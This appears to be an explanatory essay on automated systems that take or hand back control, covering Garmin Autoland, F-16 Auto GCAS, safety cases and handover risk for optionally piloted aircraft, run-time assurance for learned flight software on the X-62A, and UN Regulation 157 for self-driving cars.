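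With the cause unknown, either pilot might still have passed out, and cancelling Autoland would have removed a backup that was already working. But a reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argues that the aircraft spent ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing the mountains with an unpressurised cabin, while lower ground and better weather lay to the west. No official account has confirmed those details. If they are correct, a conscious pilot could have brought everyone down to thicker air sooner. Leaving Autoland on still seems defensible, but the pilots had to decide without knowing how reliable it was.

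### What the authorities have said since

In its first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a news report reposted on the Italian forum aviazionecivile.it, although AvBrief's headline says it had launched one. Neither agency appears to have published any findings by early December 2026.

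The FAA told The Air Current that it might update training and procedures. It also said that pilots must not use the system "unless there is an emergency", which is looser than the flight manual supplement. The King Air crew were in an emergency, but not one caused by incapacitation. Buffalo River Aviation relied instead on the pilot in command's power to break rules in an emergency, which would cover the crew's decision if the emergency made that decision necessary. The FAA has not publicly explained which interpretation other pilots should follow.

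Straub said "we're learning from this event", and Garmin expects to improve the system as more activations occur. Regulators have continued to approve it. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that the FAA and EASA cleared it for another turboprop in September 2026, and still describes it as a system for pilot incapacitation.

The number of conscious pilots who use Autoland will probably grow. In 1998 the American manufacturer Cirrus introduced a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft, and some pilots have since pulled it when they could perhaps have landed normally. Other pilots criticised them, but using the parachute became ordinary, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. Autoland is gentler on the aircraft than a parachute, so pilots have even less reason to hesitate.

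The King Air landing is also very weak evidence that Autoland is reliable. As of October 2026, it was the only recorded emergency use, and one success in one attempt gives 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. The main evidence comes from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis, which the FAA reviewed on the assumption that nobody on board could fly.

Garmin could add a button that lets pilots report that they are awake, corrects the broadcast and frees the radio while the software keeps flying. This would be useful, but it would also make Autoland a system for pilots who are able to fly. The FAA might then reasonably ask Garmin to meet the higher standard it avoided in 2020.

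### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system that takes control from the pilot for a much shorter time. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops pilots from flying an undamaged F-16 into the ground. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

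*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Kerianne Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, after falling about that far every three seconds. Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

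The software doesn't simply react to low altitude, which would make it useless to pilots who fly low on purpose. It constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Let *h*(*t*) be the predicted height *t* seconds into the escape, *g*(*t*) the highest ground nearby at that point, and *b* a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control as long as

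*h*(*t*) − *g*(*t*) ≥ *b* for every *t*.

The system takes control when the condition fails anywhere along the path. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which documents an open-source version for civil aircraft, puts the buffer at a couple of hundred feet. The buffer allows for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the prediction, and for the height lost while the computer is working. The F-16 has one escape manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so the civil version also considers climbing turns to the left and right, and takes control only when the last of the three manoeuvres is about to become impossible.

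The Air Force ranked its requirements for the ground collision avoidance system in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", according to Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains what this order means in practice. The software does nothing if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, because a pull-up while inverted would drive the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if a collision isn't imminent.

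Non-interference ranks so high because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do so after a single mistake by the system. The designers therefore set it to act only after a human pilot would have pulled up. The pilot can override the manoeuvre while it is happening, and Asia Times reports that control returns to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude.

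The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who gave the figure when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Hobbs and Li gave the same totals in 2023, so either there have been no saves since or nobody has updated the public number. Any count of saves involves some guesswork about what would have happened otherwise, but the guess is safer here than usual because the system acts only when a crash is seconds away and the pilot has missed the normal moment to recover.

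The test record is also much longer than Autoland's record in emergencies. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. The same calculation used for Joby's flying hours gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one pull-up in 550 would fail under similar conditions.

### Taking control without consent

A system that waits for permission cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Warnings have the same weakness. The student over Arizona received several, but only a conscious person could have acted on them.

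Disorientation is a harder case because the pilot is awake. A pilot in cloud may believe that a diving aircraft is level. If the takeover required the pilot's consent, the pilot would refuse because of the same mistake that caused the danger. Supporters of automatic takeover can argue that most pilots, if asked on the ground, would want to be overruled at that moment. An F-16 pilot who takes off with the system switched on has more or less agreed to this in advance.

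The strongest objection to these systems is that they may be wrong, as the MCAS software was on the Boeing 737 MAX. An override protects against this only if the pilot understands what is happening and has time to use it. It also lets a disoriented pilot override a system that is right. Making the override harder to use protects the disoriented pilot but endangers one who has correctly spotted a fault, and making it easier has the opposite effect.

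Auto GCAS does not fully resolve this dilemma, but its designers have made it rare. The system does not intervene when its sensor data are doubtful, acts so late that few deliberate manoeuvres could trigger it, and holds control for only a few seconds. As a result, it will sometimes fail to save someone. That drawback seems small, since the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, although the laboratory helped to develop the system.

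Autoland is harder to defend on these grounds. On the King Air it was in control for around 20 minutes or more, during which it chose an airport, a route over mountains and what to broadcast, and a mistake in any of these could have mattered. It also takes over on weaker evidence than Auto GCAS, which acts on measurements of the aircraft's path. An automatic Autoland start depends partly on the pilot not responding. That is good evidence of trouble when a single pilot is flying with passengers, but much weaker evidence when two pilots in oxygen masks are watching the system work and see no reason to intervene.

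Garmin could improve Autoland by having it broadcast "no pilot response" instead of "pilot incapacitation" after an automatic start. Controllers would still clear the runway, but they would also have a reason to keep calling the crew. Garmin could make this change without having to prove that Autoland is good enough for healthy pilots.

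## Building a safety case for two modes and the switch between them

The FAA approved Emergency Autoland on the assumption that nobody on board could fly, but the King Air crew then used it while awake. Engineers can set out such assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FAA approves designs by checking them against rules and doesn't ask for a single overall safety case. But a safety case helps show what engineers have to prove about an aircraft with two modes, and where the proof for one mode doesn't hold in the other.

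### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this aeroplane can carry parcels between these two airports without unacceptable risk to people on the ground". The claim has to include the intended use, because an aeroplane that is safe enough over a desert may not be safe enough over a city. Engineers then divide the claim into smaller ones until they can check each with evidence, such as a test, an analysis or a flight record. They also give an argument for why the large claim is true if all the smaller ones are.

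Assumptions are what engineers take as given. Suppose they claim that an engine fire will not bring the aeroplane down. Their evidence is a ground test in which the detector sounded within five seconds, and they argue that this leaves enough time to shut off the fuel. They have assumed that someone will hear the alarm and close the valve. If that assumption is wrong, the claim could be false even if the test was flawless. This is roughly what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the weak point was an assumption about pilots.

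### A cargo plane with three branches

An invented example is a single-engined turboprop that carries parcels over thinly populated country. On some days a pilot on board flies it by hand for part of the trip and lets software fly the rest. On other days the cockpit is empty, and the software flies while a remote pilot supervises over a radio link. In the FAA's terms this is an OPA/UAS, so the safety evaluation would have to cover it with and without a pilot on board.

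The overall claim of safety has three branches:

- The aeroplane is safe while the pilot on board is flying.
- It is safe while the software is flying and nobody on board can help.
- It is safe while control passes from one controller to another, in either direction.

The Nogales crash showed that the handover branch doesn't follow from the other two. Both consoles could fly the aircraft, but switching between them stopped the engine.

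Some evidence supports more than one branch:

| Evidence | Pilot flying | Nobody on board | Control changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength tests of the wings | Counts in full | Counts in full | Counts, if the tests cover sudden control movements |
| Hours flown by hand | Count in full | Count for the engine and airframe, not the software | Don't count |
| Hours flown by software while a pilot watches | Count for little | Count in part, if engineers work out what the pilot contributed | Only the handovers count |
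| Tests with the radio link cut | Count for little | Count in full | Count, if losing the link changes who is in control |
| Takeovers by pilots who aren't expecting them | Count for little | Don't count | Count in full |

A company that converts an old and reliable aeroplane can reuse almost all of its evidence about the airframe but hardly any of its evidence about people. It may therefore have a lot of evidence overall but very little about handovers.

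### "Someone will notice smoke"

A pilot in the cockpit can smell burning insulation, switch off the electrical equipment and land. An engineer who judges a small wiring fault to be harmless may be relying on the pilot to do this without recording that assumption. When the cockpit is empty, the same fault can burn through a control cable before anyone on the ground sees a sign of it.

The standard method of safety analysis can cover both modes if engineers repeat it for the aeroplane with no one aboard. They classify each failure by how severe its effects would be, which determines how rare it must be. The ASTM white paper on rules that use the word "pilot" gives an example. A failure that counts as "Minor" because a pilot can deal with it has a target of 10⁻³, or about one in 1,000 flight hours. Without the pilot, the same failure may be "Catastrophic", with a target of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten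 million. The same part must then fail 10,000 times less often, or the aeroplane needs another way to deal with the failure.

The ASTM paper rejects as arbitrary the suggestion that every target should become ten times stricter when the pilot leaves. The smoke example supports this view. A target ten times stricter would still let the wiring fault happen 1,000 times too often, and it would add pointless costs for parts that the pilot could never have helped with.

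Assumptions made for the empty aeroplane can also fail when a pilot is on board. If the empty aeroplane loses its radio link and heads for a town, the safest response may be to cut the engine over a field. Engineers can't keep that response when a pilot is in the cockpit. The software may also rely on the cockpit switches staying where a technician left them, but a pilot could move them. Engineers could guard against both kinds of mistake by listing the modes in which each assumption holds. Before approving a switch between modes, they would then have to check any assumption that doesn't hold in all of them.

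The smoke problem can also arise during the handover. If the pilot on board smells smoke while the software is flying, they may expect the remote pilot to have seen a warning, while the remote pilot may expect the pilot on board to report any trouble. The assumption that someone will notice holds in this case, but both pilots may still fail to act.

### Rules that use the word "pilot"

Many design rules for small aeroplanes mention a pilot, so it isn't obvious how an aeroplane with nobody on board can comply with them. In the white paper, ASTM looks for each rule's "safety intent", the harm it exists to prevent. This is easier with the US rules for small aeroplanes, which have mostly stated outcomes since 2017. The designer proposes specific criteria for achieving the outcome in a rule, then agrees with the regulator on how to show that the design meets them.

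One fire rule, for instance, is meant to stop a fire from spreading unnoticed. On an empty aeroplane, where nobody could use a hand-held extinguisher, a designer can meet the rule with an automatic system that detects and puts out fires, and show compliance in a ground test. Other rules require an aeroplane to be controllable without exceptional skill. Designers have usually shown this by having test pilots fly the aeroplane and give their opinion, but for software they could measure its performance across all approved conditions, much of it in simulation.

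About 41% of the rules that mention pilots or crew concern information going to the crew or commands coming from them. Designers can apply these rules to the remote pilot's station, or drop them where nobody has to perform the task. But they can't drop a rule for an optionally piloted aircraft if its pilot sometimes needs the information.

ASTM discusses the switch only briefly. It suggests that designers may need extra criteria for changes of control in an optionally piloted aircraft's trim system, which holds the control surfaces in position so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing on the controls. This is sensible because if the software has been holding the nose up against badly set trim, the nose will drop when the software disengages. Designers should also prevent anyone from turning automatic engine power on or off by accident, and demonstrate that this protection works for both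 onboard and remote piloting.

The contributors conclude that the existing rules are sufficient, with special conditions in some cases. Several of them work for companies that want to certify such aircraft, including Reliable Robotics, Wisk and Joby, so they have a reason to prefer this answer to years of new rulemaking. They admit a serious gap, which is that the industry has no agreed method for checking that a list of the aircraft's functions is complete, given everything it might meet in the air. Pilots have always handled whatever such lists left out.

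NASA researchers found some of those missing items in 2015, when they wrote a trial certification basis for an unmanned crop-spraying helicopter. The helicopter weighed up to 1,000 pounds and would stay below 400 feet, inside a marked field. The researchers identified 15 main hazards and compared them with the US rules for small helicopters. They kept some rules, edited others, and merged many of the most detailed ones into broader requirements. One requirement on control and stability replaced all or part of 38 paragraphs.

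Four of the hazards had no matching design rule: leaving the field, failing to avoid people on the ground, failing to avoid other aircraft, and losing the command link. Pilots of ordinary helicopters had always handled the first three by looking out of the window, and they did not need a command link.

The researchers also found that one rule can hide the need for another. When an empty helicopter crashes in an empty field, a broken rotor blade can fly out of the field and hit somebody. Rules written to protect people on board had been preventing that too. The trial basis isn't FAA policy, and it covers a machine that never carries a pilot. For the cargo plane, engineers would have to repeat the exercise for each mode and for the switch.

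The most recent of these documents is the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), a set of principles for approving highly automated aircraft. The FAA recommends describing which tasks are automated and avoiding broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft". It puts the automation of each task into one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
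|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

In a two-mode aircraft, a switch can change a task's category as well as who is steering. When the cargo plane carries a pilot, software might only assist with keeping clear of other aircraft. When the cockpit is empty and the remote pilot can't see the traffic, that task becomes autonomous, and the FAA expects autonomous automation to respond properly in all possible conditions. The FAA doesn't explain how it would approve a task that changes category during a flight. The cautious approach would be to meet the strictest requirement that applies in any mode and also test the change between categories.

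### What can go wrong in the handover

Engineers need a systematic way to fill in the handover branch, since they can't rely on remembering every past accident. One method is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situations even if no part had broken. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, by McCafferty and Bumgardner, describes using it on a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. Their team examined 33 commands and found 73 ways they could be unsafe.

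Under STPA, a command can be unsafe because it is missing, because someone gives it when they shouldn't, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. These apply well to the moment when the cargo plane's pilot takes over from the software:

- **Missing:** ice is building up and the software can't cope, but it doesn't alert the pilot.
- **Unwanted:** the pilot's sleeve catches the disconnect switch 200 feet above the runway.
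- **Badly timed:** the software releases the controls before the pilot's hands are on them.
- **Incomplete:** the pilot gets the control column back, but the software keeps adjusting the engine power.

Each item leads to a design change and a test. For the incomplete handover, one switch could disconnect everything at once, and the test crew could check every control after pressing it.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's team removed one handover problem from their list, in which the ground crew might put the guidance computer in control before turning on its power. The team decided that this would take several mistakes together, including a wrong start-up, a wrong handover and poor communication. The decision was reasonable for their project, because they wanted each item to have a single cause that they could fix, and the only consequence they had listed was lost test data. Leaving out problems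 for this reason would be a mistake in a safety case for the cargo plane. The Nogales crash also took several failures and mistakes together, and handovers tend to happen when something has already gone wrong.

### How much risk the switch adds

A simple formula shows why the handover branch can matter more than the other two. Let *f* be the share of flying time under human control, *h* the number of accidents per hour in that mode, and *a* the number per hour under automated control. Let *n* be the number of handovers per hour and *p* the chance that a handover causes an accident. Then

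hourly risk = *f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *a* + *n* × *p*.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real aircraft. Suppose the pilot flies half the time, so *f* = 0.5. The accident rate is 0.00001 per hour under the pilot and 0.000001 under the software. Control changes twice an hour, and one handover in 100,000 causes an accident, so *n* = 2 and *p* = 0.00001. The three terms are then

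- human flying: 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005
- automated flying: 0.5 × 0.000001 = 0.0000005
- handovers: 2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002

The total is 0.0000255 accidents per hour, or 2.55 in 100,000 hours. The pilot alone would have one accident in that time and the software alone would have 0.1. The combination is worse than either mode alone, and handovers account for 78% of the risk.

With these rates, sharing the flying is safer than leaving it to the pilot alone only if *n* × *p* is below 0.0000045. The designers could achieve this by allowing fewer than about one handover every two hours, or by making each handover more than four times safer. Even perfect handovers wouldn't make the combination safer than the software alone. But the pilot may still be needed in conditions where the software isn't allowed to fly, which *a* doesn't cover.

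Measuring *p* is also hard. By the reasoning used for Joby's flying hours, a company would need about 300,000 handovers without an accident to be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 0.00001. At two handovers an hour, that would take 150,000 hours of flying. In practice, engineers would have to count less serious events, such as mismatched controls or slow responses, and estimate how often these would end in a crash.

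### Why the real risk is probably higher

The formula treats *p* as though every handover were equally dangerous, but handovers tend to happen when the aeroplane is hardest to fly. The software disengages because of ice, a failed sensor or conflicting readings, and the pilot then has to take over an aeroplane already in difficulty.

Suppose that 99 handovers in 100 are routine and that one in a million of these causes an accident. For the average to be 0.00001, about one in 1,100 of the difficult handovers must cause an accident. A company that tested only routine handovers would put *p* at 0.000001 and the total risk at 0.0000075 per hour, and would conclude that the aeroplane was safer than one flown by its pilot alone. The true risk would be more than three times as high as the company's figure and more than double the pilot's.

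The human accident rate isn't fixed either. The FAA says pilots' proficiency depends on how often they perform a task. As the software takes over more of the flying, *f* falls but *h* may rise. The FAA also notes that automation can add to a pilot's workload in demanding situations, including failures. Measuring *h* with pilots who fly by hand every day would therefore underestimate it for pilots who mostly monitor the software.

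A single fault can both cause a handover and make it harder. On Air France 447, the loss of airspeed readings disconnected the autopilot and deprived the pilots of information they needed. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of autopilot failure and pilot error, as if they were independent, would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

Finally, the analyst has to decide when a handover ends. Air France 447 hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. If the analyst counted a handover as lasting ten seconds, the crash would be classified as an accident under human control, and the switch would look safe. It would be better to set a long period in advance, perhaps several minutes, and count any accident within it against the handover unless evidence shows an unrelated cause.

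### How the number of switches grows

A system with *m* modes has *m* × (*m* − 1) possible switches, because control can pass from each mode to any of the others. A system with two modes therefore has two switches, one in each direction. They need separate tests because the pilot chooses when to hand control to the software, but may be busy with something else, such as reading a map, when the software hands it back.

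If the remote pilot can also fly the cargo plane, it has at least three modes and six possible switches between them. An emergency landing mode would make four modes and 12 switches. The number grows faster if tasks change hands separately. If height, heading and speed can each be manual or automatic, there are 2³ = 8 combinations and 56 possible switches between them, even without the remote pilot.

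Designers don't have to permit all of these. They could make every change to or from remote control pass through the pilot on board, or let the emergency mode start from anywhere but end only in a landing or a takeover by the pilot. The FAA recommends reducing the variety of modes, settings and combinations that a pilot has to manage, without hiding what the system is doing. This advice is in tension with the King Air operator's complaint that Autoland was all or nothing, because each extra choice for the pilots would have given Garmin another mode, and more switches, to test.

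### Run-time assurance

The branch for the empty cockpit is especially difficult if the software has learned to fly from examples or simulations. As with Merlin's speech model, engineers can't check it line by line, and no practical number of tests covers everything it might do. One way around this is run-time assurance, which pairs the complex controller with a monitor simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a limit, a trusted backup takes over.

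It works in these steps:

1. The complex controller, which may be learned software or a human pilot, produces a command.
2. The monitor measures what the aircraft is doing and predicts whether it would still be able to stay within a limit, such as a minimum height.
3. If it would, the switching logic passes the command on unchanged.
4. If the limit is too close, the switching logic ignores the command and connects the backup, which might level the wings and climb.
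5. The switching logic returns control once some condition for release is met.

Setting the limit is harder than it sounds, because an aircraft can be doomed before it has broken any rule. Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but if it is two feet away at 100 miles an hour, no driver or computer can save it. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, is a distance *d* from the wall and can brake at a rate *b*, it can stop in time only if

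*v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 15 metres first, so the monitor must act while at least 90 metres remain. In general, the monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed, so the engineers must know well what the backup can do.

They also have to avoid switching too early. For the F-16's ground collision system, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the machine. Lift doors can reopen unnecessarily many times a day, because a false alarm delays passengers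 by a few seconds, while a missed obstruction may crush somebody.

The release in step 5 is also a handover. If the switching logic gives control back as soon as the aircraft is inside the limit, the complex controller may steer straight back towards it, and control may pass back and forth many times in a minute. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter", and it makes *n* in the risk formula very large. Alternatively, the backup can keep control until it meets a separate condition, such as reaching a safe path, or until a person decides to release it.

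With run-time assurance, the monitor doesn't become harder to check when the software behind it becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check whenever that software changes. A company could therefore update its learned pilot every month without starting the whole safety case again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, though, that the method is meant to add confidence and doesn't remove the need for some trust in the main controller. A controller that set off the backup every few minutes would be useless even if it never crashed.

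The backup system should also share as little as possible with the controller it protects. NASA's crop-spraying study proposed one that took its position from small transmitters around the field and didn't use satellite navigation or the autopilot's equipment, so a single fault in the autopilot could not have disabled it. If the helicopter was about to cross the boundary, the backup would close a fuel valve and force the helicopter down.

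### The X-62A test jet

The best-known aircraft flown by machine-learned software under this kind of protection is the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's heavily modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force and DARPA let the software fly it in late 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software had learned air combat in "billions" of simulations. It flew 21 test missions before the first dogfights, with two pilots on board who switched between versions of the software to compare them. In September 2023 the software flew against a human pilot in another aircraft.

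The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" has monitored more than 200 limits on the jet since the late 1990s. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The engineers did not change this system when they installed the learned software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. But he said the flights were rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

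The order of events in a trip is a good model for other aircraft because the jet is stable before the pilot has to fly it. This gives the pilot a few seconds to understand what has happened, time that the pilots of Air France 447 did not have.

The test flights also justified the caution. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the early flights but some differences from the simulations. If the software behaves differently in real air, billions of simulated fights can't establish that it is safe, and the trips and pilots have to guard against behavior the simulations missed. Edwards Air Force Base, home to the school, says that the pilots on board could disconnect the software independently and never had to during the dogfights. That statement doesn't include how often the automatic trips went off, which would be more useful to anyone writing a safety case.

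*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents have since flown the X-62A through 27 interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights, using an infrared sensor. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that two test programmes also showed the jet could follow AI commands within limits set by its users. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16, one of a group of ordinary fighters converted for such tests. The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so its long record with safety trips doesn't automatically apply to these fighters.

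A newer design avoids the sudden switch. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup. A number λ sets the mixture, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. The team tested the software on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on height, acceleration and position. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the aircraft stayed within all of them.

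These tests were against a human pilot, so they don't show how the design would cope with learned software, which may produce stranger commands. Mixing also makes it harder to tell who is flying. At λ = 0.4, a pilot who pulls the stick gets only part of the expected response and might mistake this for a fault. A clear display of λ might help, but the researchers would need to test it on pilots who hadn't been told what to expect.

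### Can engineers trust the monitor?

The main objection to run-time assurance is that it moves the problem of proving safety to the monitor. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) sets out what engineers would have to prove under present aviation practice. Software for the most critical functions must meet level A, the strictest of five levels of assurance. Engineers may develop a complex function to the less demanding level C if a level A monitor protects it. They must then show that the monitor detects every dangerous failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can show such complete detection for learned software.

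The cargo plane's software might use a camera to find the runway and mistake a taxiway for it. The plane's speed, height and angle of descent would all be normal, so a monitor that checks only these would let it land among waiting aircraft. Engineers could add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images, but many such monitors also rely on machine learning and would need their own safety case.

The switching logic may be no simpler. A backup is usually less capable than the software it replaces, so in some situations switching to it makes things worse. Deciding when to switch may therefore be a safety function in itself, and it depends on knowing where the learned software performs badly. Fenn and colleagues note that developers may work this out less rigorously than a level A monitor requires.

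Supporters can reply that the monitor has to establish only that the aircraft can still reach safety if the backup takes over now, and doesn't have to judge whether the software is right. When the danger is hitting the ground, flying too slowly or leaving an approved area, this depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure with separate sensors. If they can specify the switching logic precisely, they may also be able to prove mathematically that it meets the specification. Fenn and colleagues themselves accept that there is compelling evidence for run-time assurance in aviation, and cite the F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

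The reply is convincing for limits of that kind but much weaker for mistakes about what a camera has seen. Engineers could stop the taxiway landing by comparing the aeroplane's position with a stored map of the runway, but only because they had anticipated the mistake. With run-time assurance, engineers have to complete a list of limits instead of verifying a whole learned program. This is a real gain because the list is far shorter and other people can review it, but nobody can prove that it contains everything.

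When a safety trip goes off in the X-62A, the last step is to give control to a pilot in the cockpit. When the cargo plane's cockpit is empty, the backup has to keep flying, find an airport and land by itself. Emergency Autoland already does much of this, but only for emergencies. In the cargo plane, the same software would be the trusted part of the system, and under the practice Fenn and colleagues describe, it would have to meet the strict standard that Garmin avoided.

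## Cars approved to drive themselves until the driver is called back

Unlike an aeroplane, a car can stop when its software reaches its limits. Regulators relied on this when they wrote *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), their first step towards approving cars that drive themselves. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways for long periods and call the driver back when they can't continue. The person who takes over is an ordinary driver rather than a test pilot or technician, and may have bought the car last week and been watching a film a moment earlier.

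Engineers call cars that drive themselves until the driver is called back Level 3, on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no help from a driver in the conditions its makers designed it for. National law determines what a Level 3 driver may do behind the wheel and who is liable after a crash.

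### Switching on and staying available

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. It must refuse to start unless all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safety.
- The recorder that logs changes of control is working.
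- The weather and the road are suitable.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

As soon as one of these conditions fails during the journey, the car normally has to ask the driver to take over. The car's software enforces most of its limits, whereas the crew of an optionally piloted aircraft must remember to disengage the remote system below its minimum height. Enforcement by software is sensible for a product that anyone with a licence can use.

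The car also monitors the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It also checks for signs that the driver is awake and available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

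A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and at least 10 seconds of the takeover request. At 130 km/h (81 mph), the car would travel about two kilometres before it began to stop. This is less alarming than it would be in a car that needed its driver, because the software is still driving and has to deal with whatever happens on the way.

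### The request to take over

The car has to recognise every situation in which it will need the driver. If the situation is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must call the driver back early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If the situation is unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car must call the driver back as soon as it detects the problem.

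The request then follows a timetable:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Films and games on its own screens stop immediately, and the software keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop by itself, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

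A film on the driver's phone would keep playing, because the rule on screens applies only to those built into the car.

Ten seconds would be useless in many emergencies, so the regulation leaves those to the software. Suppose another car cuts in front, travelling more slowly by *v* metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared removes that difference over a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6). Dividing by *v* gives the time this distance represents at the closing speed, and the regulation adds 0.35 seconds. If the other car has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds and keeps its speed, the software must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

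*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, this is about 1.2 seconds. Few drivers could look up from a book and brake in that time. The software also must not switch itself off in response to a harder case.

At 130 km/h, the car's sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, or about four seconds of driving. That may be too short to give the driver ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry, but the car can stop in about 130 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

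### Stopping without the driver

If the driver doesn't respond to the request to take over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Within that limit, stopping from 130 km/h takes at least nine seconds and 163 metres. The car must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the car.

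A car stopped in a fast lane is a serious hazard, so a system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop. It might still stop in its own lane if traffic or a fault prevents it from crossing to the side. The stop is a fallback that reduces the danger of an unresponsive driver but does not eliminate it.

After a severe failure, such as one in the brakes or an essential computer, the car may begin to stop immediately instead of following the timetable, and it may no longer be able to meet all the requirements. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures it treats as severe.

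### Taking control back

The driver can take over at any time by steering with more than a threshold force, set so that a knee against the wheel doesn't count. The threshold varies with whether the driver seems attentive. Braking harder than the software also overrides its control of the speed, but the software keeps steering unless the driver is holding the wheel, to avoid leaving the car with nobody steering.

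The requirements for the off switch address the same concern. The manufacturer must prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press, and ensure that the driver is steering when the system switches off. During a takeover request, the driver can also take control by grasping the wheel if the car detects that the driver is attentive, usually from the direction of the eyes or head.

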